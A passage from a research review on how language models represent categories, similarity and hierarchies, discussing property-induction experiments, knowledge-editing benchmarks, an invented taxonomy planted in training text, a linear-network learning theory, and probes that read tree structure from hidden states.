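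They also tested the swaps on the pairs where category and similarity conflict, namely low-similarity members, such as the hose, and high-similarity non-members, such as the spear. The table gives the share of swaps at each model's best location that had the effect predicted from category membership.

| Model | People's judgments, all pairs | Conflicting pairs | Text vectors, all pairs | Conflicting pairs |
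|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category and similarity are entangled in the models. The drop is clear for people's judgments, but part of it may have a simpler cause. Across all pairs, the swaps succeed about as often as the models answer by category without a swap. If a model's judgment about spears is uncertain, copying it into another prompt will copy the uncertainty too. The experiment shows where in the network the answer forms, but it adds less independent evidence about similarity than the table suggests.

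"Entangled" is also a strong word for one trained rotation's failure to separate category membership from similarity. The two agreed in about two-thirds of the training prompts when the researchers used people's judgments of similarity, so a rotation that mixed them could score well. Training only on pairs where they conflict would be a better way to look for a part of the hidden state that encodes membership alone.

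### A robin is a bird and also resembles one

A researcher who wants to hold similarity constant must first choose how to measure it. In the text vectors, a headlight is closer to "vehicle" (0.82) than a sled is (0.70), presumably because people mention headlights when they write about cars. In the measure based on people's choices, a bee is closer to "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82). This second measure also partly reflects category membership, because Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the vectors for individual birds to get the one for "bird".

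Any effect of membership that remains after controlling for one measure of similarity could therefore come from another kind. Rodriguez and colleagues note that people use different kinds of similarity for different properties: bears and whales probably share an artery, while tigers and eagles might share a way of studying their food before attacking. The word "daxable" doesn't indicate which kind is relevant.

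Conversely, uncertainty about category membership could look like an effect of similarity. The larger Gemma model may have given the hose 0.76 because it was unsure whether a hose is a garden tool, even if it applies strict inheritance. Sloman could rule this out for people because they agreed that penguins are birds. For a model, one could ask whether a hose is a garden tool, then check whether similarity still predicts the answers about "daxable" among items whose membership it affirms with equal confidence.

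Category and similarity can also be parts of one calculation. The similarity-coverage model, which Osherson and colleagues proposed for human property induction, scores an argument from premises such as "flies have it" to a conclusion c such as "bees have it". In the version that Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, used, the score is

½ max_p sim(p, c) + ½ average_i [max_p sim(p, i)],

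where p runs over the premises and i over the members of the smallest category that includes both premises and conclusion. The first term is the similarity between the conclusion and the closest premise. The second, called coverage, measures how well the premises represent the whole category.

If the only premise is about flies and the conclusion is about bees, that category is insects. Adding the premise that orangutans have the property widens the category to animals. Most animals resemble neither flies nor orangutans, so coverage falls and the argument can become weaker. The calculation uses the category only to determine which similarities to average, but removing the category would change the prediction.

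Han and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 110 people on 792 pairs of arguments, which tested 11 psychological effects in each of three domains (mammals, birds and vehicles). People significantly preferred the argument that the theory predicts is stronger in 20 of the 33 combinations, GPT-4 in 19 and GPT-3.5 in only 2. GPT-4 matched people on effects that depend on similarity or typicality. But when a premise from outside the category was added, as with the orangutan, GPT-4 rated arguments about a specific animal or vehicle as stronger in all three domains, while people rated them as weaker in two. Han and colleagues suggest that people expect a helpful speaker to choose relevant examples, and so take the orangutan as a sign that the property isn't specific to insects. They report results for the best of several prompts, so GPT-4's score may be somewhat too high.

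### Robins with penguins nearby

Associations between words can also produce answers that look like inheritance. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, tested 22 models, the largest with 6 billion weights. They compared the probability of "can fly" after "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug" with its probability when the wug was a penguin. The probability was higher for the right bird in 68.9% of such cases, where guessing would give 50%. But it might be higher only because "robin" and "fly" often appear together in the training text. When models failed the plain version of a question, which compared "a robin can fly" with "a penguin can fly", they still got the wug version right 41% of the time, so some correct answers did not depend on the knowledge they seemed to require.

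To control for association, the researchers put both birds in every prompt: "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin." They then checked whether the model gave "can fly" a higher probability for the wug than for the dax. Accuracy was 47.2% in this order and 59.2% with the penguin sentence first. The average, which cancels any preference for the animal introduced last, was 53%, barely better than guessing. The largest of the 22 models did worst in the harder order, at 26 points below chance, and all versions of GPT-3 were also below chance on a smaller sample.

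Those models had received only the sentences. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, added instructions and worked examples, and some models then showed real property inheritance. But when the task was slightly reformulated, some relied on superficial cues in the prompt. The newer models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested did much better than the 2022 models, but their prompts contained no competing animal, so their scores don't show that the problem has gone away.

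### Moving an item to another category

All these experiments state the new fact in the prompt. Knowledge editing instead changes a fact stored in the model's weights, and a researcher can then check whether related answers change too. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) made 976 edits to Llama-2 7B that moved an item to a new category, for example by turning a cobra into a dog. They then asked multiple-choice questions about properties, such as whether the cobra barks.

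The study compared three methods of giving a model a new fact. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the fact. ROME makes a small change to the weights that is meant to alter one association. In-context editing leaves the weights unchanged and begins the prompt with a sentence like "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog". Nineteen people also answered the same kind of question, with the same instruction to imagine.

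| Share of correct answers | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | – |
| Properties that should change | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Properties that should stay | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Guessing would give about 0.25. After fine-tuning, the model nearly always called the cobra a dog but did no better than chance on the properties that should follow. Rodriguez and colleagues object that such tests assume pure inheritance by category and ignore similarity, since a cobra called a dog is still quite unlike one. This objection is somewhat weaker because people, who are also sensitive to similarity, reached 0.86 on the same task.

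Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question about facts of all kinds in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If a model is edited to place Rome in France, it should also place the Colosseum there. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 2,000 edits based on recent facts, 1,000 on random facts and 1,000 on facts about popular subjects. They counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. For conclusions that follow by a logical rule (if Ann is Bob's sibling, Bob is Ann's), LLaMA 7B edited with the ROME method scored 54% on the random facts and 22% on the popular ones.

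Later editing methods have not done much better on these conclusions. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores of 19% to 26% for three methods, including its own, on 100 popular edits, and *ChainEdit* (2025) calls these conclusions the most challenging category. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each covers only the edits that succeeded. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 of 100 edits succeeded, depending on the condition.

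### Whether a failed edit shows disconnected knowledge

One could reply that the editing method failed, and that the model's knowledge may have been well connected before the edit. ROME searches for a change that makes the model complete one sentence differently, and its objective does not favour changes that carry over to other facts. Its failures are therefore weak evidence about how the model's knowledge was connected beforehand.

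The comparison with in-context editing supports this reply. On the random facts in RippleEdits, the same LLaMA model averaged 49% over all types of question with ROME and 83% when the prompt stated the new fact. The model could therefore connect the new fact to others it had stored, even though ROME's edit didn't produce the same connections. Part of the advantage may come from copying the prompt, since *PropMEND* (2025) found that for 32% of the questions it took from RippleEdits, the answer appears word for word in the edited fact. In-context editing also scored only 0.47 in TAXI on the properties that should change. Damage to the weights can't explain that low score, but it might reflect the weakness of a small model from 2023.

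Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of LLaMA after edits with ROME. The model gave its old answer in only about a fifth of them. In the rest, it declined to answer or produced something wrong or unrelated. These errors don't look like those of a model with isolated links, which would keep giving its old answers to related questions. The edits affected other facts too, but not in the way that logic requires.

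How far a change spreads may depend on which facts share weights. Suppose a small training step moves the weights against the gradient g₁, the direction in which the error on the edited fact grows fastest. The error on a related fact with gradient g₂ then changes by about

−η g₁ · g₂,

where η is the size of the step. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning one fact helps with the other, and if they are perpendicular it has almost no effect. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tests a measure of this kind by correlating it with success on related questions. Two facts can have similar gradients without either following from the other, so spreading by shared weights can resemble inheritance in some cases and fail in others.

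A model may also have stored a property twice, once with the category and once with the member. If the training text often mentions that cobras slither, editing the model to class the cobra as a dog leaves that fact in place, and the fact can override what the cobra would inherit from dogs. A model that stores properties twice could still use categories, as people do, but edits should then work better for items it has less information about. In TAXI, ROME's score on properties that should change was 0.45 for rarely mentioned items and 0.40 for common ones. The difference is much larger in RippleEdits, where the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J scored 54% on logical conclusions after edits to random facts and under 6% after edits to popular ones. Cohen and colleagues offer another explanation, that popular subjects have more related facts to update. Sobotka and colleagues avoid both problems by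 using invented entities.

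## An invented taxonomy planted in training text

Sobotka and colleagues invented entities and their properties, and mixed statements about them into the ordinary training text of two families of language models. This let them control how often each entity appeared with each property, which nobody can do for real birds such as robins and sparrows.

### Eight entities and fourteen shared properties

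The entities and properties are pseudowords, pronounceable non-words that a program derives from English. A typical statement is "bisder chubbles bragely". No model has read about bisders before, so its predictions about them have to come from the planted statements. Prior knowledge isn't perfectly excluded, because an invented name can resemble a real word, as "cokol" resembles "sokol", the Czech word for falcon. Sobotka and colleagues ran each experiment with three different sets of invented words, so one such name is unlikely to explain the results.

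The taxonomy is a tree with eight entities at the bottom. They form four pairs of siblings, the pairs form two groups of four, and the top of the tree covers all eight. Each of these seven categories has two properties that hold for every entity in it. Each entity belongs to three categories, so it has six shared properties, and the closer two entities are in the tree, the more of these they have in common.

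| Relation to a given entity | Number of entities | Shared properties in common |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling | 1 | 6 |
| Same group of four, other pair | 2 | 4 |
| Other group of four | 4 | 2 |

The text never names the pairs or groups. It only links one entity to one property at a time, in 30 phrasings such as "Research confirms that…". Each passage about the shared properties covers all eight entities in randomly ordered sentences, so siblings' names don't tend to appear closer together there than other names do. A model can recover the tree only by learning which entities share properties, much as the calendar was recoverable from word vectors for months because of seasonal words.

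Sobotka and colleagues planted the taxonomy in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion. They started from checkpoints, copies that the developers saved partway through the original training. Each training step used 32 passages. In each of the first 5,000 steps, 28 passages continued the original training text and four contained planted sentences, which made up about 2% to 4% of the text. The next 5,000 steps used no planted sentences.

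Every fact appeared at every training step, so each model was trained on it at least 5,000 times. Real facts about obscure things don't recur so regularly. But when Sobotka and colleagues planted the facts less often, the models failed to memorise even those stated in the text, so they had nothing to generalise from.

### The withheld property and the induction advantage

One entity, say "bisder", has an additional property that the training text never states for its sibling, "ruper". Sobotka and colleagues call this a probe property, but it is unrelated to the probes that read vectors. Each of the other six entities also has its own property, which serves as a control. These properties share a verb and differ only in the adverb, so the test is which adverb a model predicts after "ruper chubbles". All the adverbs have the same number of tokens, so length doesn't favor any of them.

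The induction advantage is the difference between two log-probabilities, averaged over 12 phrasings f:

A = (1/12) Σ_f [ log P(p | f, ruper) − (1/6) Σ_i log P(c_i | f, ruper) ].

Here p is bisder's adverb and c_1 to c_6 are the control adverbs. If a model gave bisder's adverb a probability of 4% and each control adverb 1%, the advantage would be log 4, or about 1.4. Ten of the 12 phrasings did not occur in the planted text, so a model can't score well just by completing sentences it has memorised.

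In both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the probability of bisder's adverb was highest for bisder itself, which measures memorisation. It was lower for ruper, but still well above the average for the control adverbs. All three probabilities rose during training on the planted text. Part of this rise is unrelated to the tree, since a model that learns which adverbs follow "chubbles" will give all of them a higher probability after any name. The evidence for the tree is therefore the gap between bisder's adverb and the controls for ruper.

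That gap disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the fourteen shared properties from the training text. Changing the training text identifies the cause more directly than studying finished models could. A model that stored only isolated links would show no gap in either condition. The order of the three probabilities also held at the original Pythia batch size of 1,024 passages, which reduced the planted share of the text to about 0.1%. The gap took longer to appear at that size.

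After the planting, entities that were closer in the tree also had more similar hidden states in a middle layer. To recover the tree, Sobotka and colleagues used a clustering method that joins the eight entities into four pairs, the pairs into two groups and the groups into one, keeping the distances within each pairing as small as possible. The result matched the planted tree exactly in OLMo 2 1B and almost exactly in Pythia 160M. Before the planting, the method did not recover the right tree from either model's hidden states.

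This method always produces a balanced tree with two branches at each split, so it can show which entities belong together but not the tree's shape. There are 105 ways to divide eight entities into pairs and three ways to join four pairs. With 315 possible trees, an exact match by chance is unlikely, even though the published trees come from a single run per model. But Sobotka and colleagues did not alter the hidden states to test whether the extension to siblings depends on this geometry.

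### Why networks learn broad distinctions first

Sobotka and colleagues interpret the geometry as support for a theory of how networks learn categories. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network that has two layers of weights and computes only weighted sums:

ŷ = W₂W₁x.

The input x indicates an item, and the output ŷ lists its predicted properties. A single layer could compute the same outputs, but two layers learn them in a different order.

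A small example has four items: canary, salmon, oak and rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Each item has three properties and shares two of them with its sibling and one with each of the other two items, so the counts for "canary" are (3, 2, 1, 1).

The theory divides the table of items and properties into patterns, each with a singular value s that measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. The square of s is an eigenvalue of the table of counts. For the contrast between animals and plants, (1, 1, −1, −1), the row for "canary" gives

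3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3,

so s = √3. The pattern that all items have in common has s = √7, and the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have s = 1.

If a pattern's strength in the network is a, training changes it at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ,

where τ sets the unit of time. The factor a is there because each layer learns through the other. While both layers barely represent a pattern, neither can improve much, so learning starts slowly and then speeds up. Starting from a small strength ε, a pattern takes about

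t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

to reach its full strength. The table gives these times for ε = 0.01, along with the times for a network with one layer, where the formula is τ ln(s/ε).

| Pattern | Singular value | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all items have in common | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 2.1τ | 5.6τ |
| Animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 3.0τ | 5.2τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |
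| Oak against rose | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |

With two layers, the network separates animals from plants well before it separates a canary from a salmon. Between these two stages, it predicts "can fly" at a strength of ½ for both animals. Each of the two broad patterns contributes ¼, and the network has not yet learned the contrast between canary and salmon that would move the prediction to 1 for the canary and 0 for the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary errors to children's belief that worms have bones.

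The theory also predicts how far a new property spreads. Suppose the network learns that canaries have property X, and that only the weights from the hidden layer to X change. Its prediction for another item j is then

ŷ_j = h_j · h_canary / |h_canary|²,

where h stands for an item's hidden vector. The values below follow from this formula for the four-item example.

| Patterns learned so far | X for salmon | X for oak or rose |
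|---|---|---|
| Only what all items have in common | 1 | 1 |
| Also animals against plants | 1 | 0.21 |
| All four | 0.37 | 0.14 |

At first the network extends the property to everything, and later mainly to close relatives. Children's inferences narrow in a similar way as they grow up.

The planted taxonomy is this example with each item replaced by two identical entities and each property by two properties. For a network that had learned only the shared properties, the formula gives 1 for the sibling, 0.37 for the neighbouring pair and 0.14 for the other group. The formula thus predicts the direction of the result in Pythia and OLMo 2, although these models are not linear networks. The induction advantage averages over the controls from both groups, so it can't confirm the finer difference between 0.37 and 0.14.

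### When hierarchies appear during training

The recovered trees match what the theory predicts for the end of training, but they don't show whether the model learned broad distinctions first. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence on the order. It trained a transformer for 150,000 steps on an artificial grammar with three levels of word categories and examined the word vectors every 1,000 steps. The broadest categories had separated by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000.

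Categories can become readable much sooner when a model trains on ordinary text. Of the 35 word categories that He and colleagues tracked in the output vectors of Pythia 160M, 19 became readable at step 256 of 143,000. In Pythia 1B, the median category became readable at step 512. These steps are for individual categories, so they don't show whether "animal" became readable before "bird".

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, studied a different kind of hierarchy. They generated text with a grammar that expands a document into sections, paragraphs, sentences and words, and trained a model with 17 million weights on it. By about step 4,000, the model gave nearly all its probability to words that the grammar allowed. It took longer to learn the more abstract structure. Using a probe, they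 found that distances between the words' hidden states matched their distances in the grammatical tree. In the middle layers, links inferred from these distances matched about 90% of the true links.

Around step 6,000, the model also learned to find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in its input and copy what followed. Rohweder and colleagues report that this ability coincided with the tree-like geometry and never developed in a comparison model trained on text with only short-range patterns. They also connect the two stages of learning with sudden drops in the model's prediction error, but this connection is doubtful because they attribute two such drops to the comparison model in the caption of their plot.

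The trees in this study describe how words combine into sentences, so they are not evidence about taxonomies. They appear at the same time as copying, but that doesn't show that the model uses the geometry to copy. The study does show that a transformer can come to reflect a hierarchy in the process that generated its training text, and may do so well after it has learned which words can come next.

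### Similarity without a stored category

This theory does not require a stored category. In the formula for property X, the property generalizes to the salmon because the salmon's hidden vector resembles the canary's, and no part of the network is dedicated to representing "animal". Sloman proposed a similar account of human induction in 1993, based on features rather than explicit categories.

The planted tree can't show whether a model relies on category or similarity, because the two always agree in it: an entity's sibling is always the one that shares the most properties with it. Earlier studies of property inference over real categories could at least try to separate the two by comparing hoses with spears. Sobotka and colleagues note that they could have added a label such as "is an animal", but that it would formally be one more shared property. That is true mathematically, but a person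 who hears that a muffelet is a dog can draw many conclusions from the label at once, which an ordinary property such as "is brown" doesn't allow.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether a label can do this by itself. They took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced its words with nonsense words, and fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 2,200 short articles about it. For some categories, the articles stated only the parent. The model then had to choose between properties that followed from this parent and properties from elsewhere in the hierarchy.

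These questions remained very difficult for the model, but it did better on conclusions about categories with more facts in the articles. Putting the articles in the prompt instead of the training text helped little with the hard questions. The similarity account predicts this gap between the two kinds of question, since a category known only by its parent has no other properties to make it similar to its relatives. Rumelhart's network passed a comparable test with the sparrow, so relying on similarity doesn't rule out success, but a single label may be too little in a large model.

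The failure could have other causes. A name with only one fact gets little training, so the model may not have learned the fact well. For their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only about an eighth of the articles in the prompt, which may have left out the one sentence that mattered. They also tested only one model, from 2024.

A defender of categories can reply that the network of Saxe and colleagues does store them in a graded form. A direction in its hidden layer separates birds from fish, and the most typical birds lie furthest along it. That direction is paired with a list of properties that works as a prototype of the category. Whether this counts as a stored category partly depends on definition, but cases like the whale, where category and similarity conflict, would distinguish the accounts.

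Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or noisier taxonomy to weaken their effect but not reverse it. This is plausible for random noise, but a few planted entities like whales, with the label of one category and most of the properties of another, might reverse the effect for those entities. Real categories also overlap, and living in water groups animals differently than having lungs does. A tree of eight entities without exceptions can't show how a model handles exceptions or overlap.

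### Properties that appear only in the prompt

Sobotka and colleagues also trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on the shared properties alone and gave the individual properties only in the prompt. They left out Pythia 160M because it could not copy a property from earlier in a prompt. When the prompt repeated the individual properties a few times, the models again extended the withheld property to the sibling more than they extended the controls.

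This rules out one explanation of the main result. During training, a weight change for "bisder" may also affect "ruper" because the two have similar vectors. But a model's weights don't change while it reads a prompt, so here the model must have used the learned grouping to interpret a new fact. It could still have done so through similarity, for instance by treating the new fact about "bisder" as partly relevant to any name with a similar hidden state.

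In a second experiment, the prompt contradicted the training. Training had made the models more likely to extend a property from one entity to a second than to a third, but the properties listed in the prompt grouped the first entity with the third. As the researchers repeated the list, the third entity became the more likely choice. The models therefore don't apply the trained grouping rigidly, and a prompt can correct an outdated taxonomy or mislead a model that had the right one.

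### Forgetting and regrouping

Changing the grouping by further training was harder. Sobotka and colleagues first trained models on one taxonomy and then on another that put the same names into different categories. The models gradually lost the first grouping, and they learned the second less well than models that had never seen the first. Sobotka and colleagues attribute this to interference from the old categories. But their comparison models skipped the first phase, so the experiment doesn't show whether the conflict mattered or whether any earlier taxonomy would have had the same effect. Training models first on a taxonomy with different names would test this.

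Even without any conflict, both the memorised facts and the extension to siblings decayed within a few hundred steps once the planted sentences stopped. The tree was no more durable than the facts it came from, whereas a person can still know that sparrows are birds after forgetting where they read about them. The result may depend on how small the taxonomy is, since nothing in the rest of the training text reinforced it.

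### Larger models generalise less from the same data

With the planted text held constant, the induction advantage fell as models got larger, and it was highest in the smallest model of each family, Pythia 70M and OLMo 2 1B. But with a few exceptions, later checkpoints of the same model, which had more training before the planting, extended the withheld property more strongly. Training on more ordinary text seems to better prepare a model to group new things by their properties.

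Sobotka and colleagues hypothesise that grouping the entities helps small models more than large ones, because small models learn individual facts slowly. The shared properties amount to 48 separate facts (eight entities with six properties each), but a model that groups the entities needs to learn only fourteen properties and each entity's group. A large model may memorise the 48 facts so quickly that there is little pressure to find the groups.

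Two consequences of the hypothesis held in the Pythia models. Larger models memorised faster, and they had a smaller induction advantage over the first 1,000 steps. Neither finding shows that fast memorisation caused the weaker generalisation. Each model also kept the learning rate from its original training, so size may not have been the only relevant difference.

The planted text may also give models a reason not to extend the withheld property. The six control entities form three pairs of siblings, and the siblings in each pair have different adverbs after the same verb. A model that learns this pattern should predict a different adverb for ruper than for bisder. If larger models learn the pattern better, their lower scores would come from a finer generalisation instead of rote memory. Giving both siblings in some control pairs the same adverb would test this explanation.

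Other research only partly supports a trade-off between memorisation and generalisation. *Too Big to Think* (2025) trained small transformers on invented arithmetic and factual tasks. The smallest ones extended the arithmetic rules to new cases but could not memorise the facts, while the larger ones memorised the facts but could not extend the rules. However, *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared three Qwen2.5 models and found that larger models over-memorised more with long training but still generally did better on test questions, so memorisation and generalisation can increase together.

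*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) suggests how model size could affect the spread of a fact. Huang and colleagues added new tasks to the training of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones. The gradients of different tasks interfered less in the larger models, so frequent tasks did not erase what the models had learned about rare ones. Less overlap between gradients protects a rare fact, but overlap also spreads a fact about bisder to ruper during training. The study measured overlap between tasks, not between siblings, so the link between model size and the spread of a fact is still a conjecture.

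The amount of planted data probably matters too. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that as a dataset grows, models first memorise more about its individual texts and then less, presumably because they run out of capacity and switch to learning more general knowledge. Facts about eight entities are far too few to fill the capacity of a model with billions of weights. Developers usually increase training data along with model size, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more exposure before they group entities into categories. Their result therefore applies to a fixed amount of planted text. Experiments that vary both model size and the amount of planted text would be needed to find out whether large models catch up.

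## Finding a path through a tree given in the prompt

Sobotka and colleagues put new properties in the prompt, but their models had learned the categories in training. A prompt can also contain the whole hierarchy. In May 2026, researchers introduced H-probes, linear probes that recover a tree's structure from a model's hidden states. The tree is given in the prompt, and the model writes out a path through it. The model must produce several links in the right order, whereas steering "Paris" from France to Germany changes only one. The researchers conclude that models represent hierarchy in the reasoning process, as well as in concepts and grammar.

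### A path through seven nodes

Each tree in the main experiment has a root with two children, and most also have four grandchildren. The researchers labeled the nodes with numbers and reshuffled the numbers for every tree. In one tree, the root is 5 and its children are 0 and 3. Node 0 has children 6 and 2, and node 3 has children 4 and 1. The researchers gave the model the tree as a text drawing and asked for the shortest path between two nodes. They also told it to reason step by step and put the path on the last line.

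The path from 6 to 4 is 6 0 5 3 4. The tree distance between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest path between them, so 6 and 4 are four links apart, and 6 and 5 are two apart. A node's depth is its distance from the root. The depths along this path are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2.

Half of the 1,000 tasks add a stop on the way. For example, a path from 6 to 3 with a stop at 2 is 6 0 2 0 5 3, which passes through 0 twice. Because the numbers are random, the model has to get the links from the drawing.

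### Probes for distance and depth

The researchers took the hidden states at the node numbers in the last line of the answer. In each layer, they found the ten directions along which these vectors vary most, called principal components. Ten components capture about 90% of the variation in most layers, and they reduce each hidden state to a list z of ten numbers. The distance probe is a table of weights B that turns z into two to five numbers. The researchers fitted B so that, for nodes i and j in the same answer,

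|B(z_i − z_j)| ≈ tree distance between i and j.

The depth probe is a single direction, so it estimates a node's depth with one weighted sum. The researchers fitted both probes on half of the answers, tested them on the other half, and compared them with baselines fitted to shuffled data.

The distance probe adapts the method from *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, which looks for a sentence's grammatical tree in the distances between word vectors. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues had already used probes to test whether a model builds an internal tree of the steps that lead to an answer.

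The distance probe would make some errors even if a model encoded the tree perfectly. Node 0 is one link from each of its three neighbours (5, 6 and 2), which are two links from each other. To match these distances in ordinary geometry, 0 would have to lie midway between 5 and 6 and also midway between 5 and 2, which would put 6 and 2 in the same place.

### Fit, accuracy and position in the answer

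The study covered six models. Three are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model, and three are older Qwen 1.5 Chat models. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved exactly, the mean squared error of the five-dimensional distance probe, and the correlation between predicted and true depth.

| Model | Tasks solved | Distance error | Depth correlation |
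|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 2.5% | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 7B | 7.1% | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 14B | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

An error of 1.30 means the probe is typically off by a little more than one link, on distances from 0 to 4. For the best model, it is off by about 0.6 links. Among the R1-distilled models, the distance probe fits better for models that solve more tasks. The chat models all have about the same distance error, although the largest solves seven times as many tasks as the smallest. The figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer for each model on the test data.

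Position in the answer could explain the distance fits more simply than a representation of the tree. On a shortest path, two nodes are as many links apart in the tree as they are places apart in the answer. In 6 0 5 3 4, for example, 6 and 3 are three links and three places apart. A probe that measured only position would therefore get every pair right in any correct answer that has no stop.

Models encode the order and position of items in a prompt. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) used principal components to find a subspace for the order of entities in a text, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reports that hidden states for the options in a multiple-choice question cluster by position. Shuffled baselines can't rule out position as an explanation, because shuffling breaks the link with position as well as the link with the tree.

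Paths with an intermediate stop can show whether the vectors reflect distance in the tree or position in the path, because these paths can double back. In the path 6 0 2 0 5 3, counting positions gives the wrong tree distance for 6 of the 15 pairs. The researchers show examples in which the vectors match tree distance even when a path doubles back, but they chose these examples for their quality. The vectors for the two visits to node 0 may also be close together just because both tokens are "0".

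Position would also help explain why the fit improves with accuracy. A wrong path may jump between unconnected nodes, so the order of nodes in the path no longer matches the links in the tree. The smallest R1-distilled model gave usable vectors for 72% of its answers, although only 23% were correct, so its data probably include many such paths.

Depth is a better test because it falls and then rises along a path like 6 0 5 3 4, so counting positions from the start does not reveal it. But the depth probes are weak, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in depth.

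The researchers also applied the probes to trees with three or four levels below the root, some with up to half their nodes missing. Distance transferred well, but depth transferred poorly. The distance result would be expected if the probe tracked position, because places in the answer still match links on a longer path. The depth probe had to extrapolate beyond the depths it was fitted on, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the models encode depth. Scoring the distance probe only on pairs where position and the tree give different distances would show how much of the good transfer is due to the tree.

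### Removing the subspace

To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers removed them and had the models answer again. The five directions of the distance probe and the one for depth together span a six-dimensional subspace. If the columns of Q are six perpendicular directions of length one that span it, the edit at a chosen layer is

h ← h − QQᵀh,

which sets the hidden state's component along each of the six directions to zero. On tasks the models had originally solved, this lowered accuracy more than removing a random subspace of the same size did.

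A random subspace is a weak control here. Each hidden state of the 14B R1-distilled model has 5,120 dimensions, so six random directions contain on average 6/5,120, or about 0.1%, of the variation. The probes' directions lie within the ten components that contain about 90% of it. Removing the probes' directions may do more damage than removing random ones because it removes more of the information that distinguishes one answer token from another, such as which number it is.

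The researchers also removed the leading principal components of the tree tokens, which did at least as much damage as removing the probes' subspace. The damage from removing that subspace therefore can't be attributed to the loss of the hierarchy in particular. The result doesn't show that the tree is irrelevant, since the leading components may contain it. A fairer control would remove six random directions from within the same ten components.

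The distance probe also fit substantially better when the researchers kept 50 components instead of 10, but removing the resulting subspace affected the predictions less. They accept that a small subspace does not fully capture the hierarchy. The ten-component version isolates the part that is easiest to interpret.

### Mathematics problems and HiBench

GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, contains no trees. The researchers collected 400 written solutions from each of the two 14B models and used a language model to identify which earlier steps each step depends on. A step can depend on several others, so the resulting graph is not always a tree. They then averaged the hidden states over each step's tokens and fitted the same probes. The best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth in the R1-distilled model, and 0.26 and 0.52 in the chat model.

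The next table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on problems that each model had solved before the removal.

| Subspace removed | R1-distilled Qwen 14B | Qwen 1.5 Chat 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Depth and distance | 4.40 | 39.02 |

The R1-distilled model had solved 91% of its problems, so 5.49 and 2.75 points correspond to about 20 and 10 problems. Removing both subspaces also lowered accuracy less than removing the distance subspace alone, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise. The chat model lost many more problems, roughly 100, compared with 19 when the random subspace was removed. It writes shorter solutions in which most steps depend on the previous one, and the researchers think its computation is more fragile. They don't take the larger loss as evidence of a stronger hierarchy.

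The problem of position also recurs in such short chains, because if each step depends on the previous one, its depth in the graph is just its number in the solution. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026), which fits similar probes to graphs of reasoning steps, raises the relevant question of whether hidden states encode more about such a graph than the written solution already contains.

*HiBench* (2025) evaluated 20 language models from 10 families on questions about hierarchical structures. The H-probes researchers used two of its question types with the R1-distilled 14B model. Depth was easy to read (correlation 0.91) but distance was not (0.37), the reverse of the transfer to deeper trees. The model answered almost none of the questions about leaves, the nodes without children, so only the 82 questions about the common ancestor of two nodes are informative. It got 33 of them right.

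| | No removal | Probe subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
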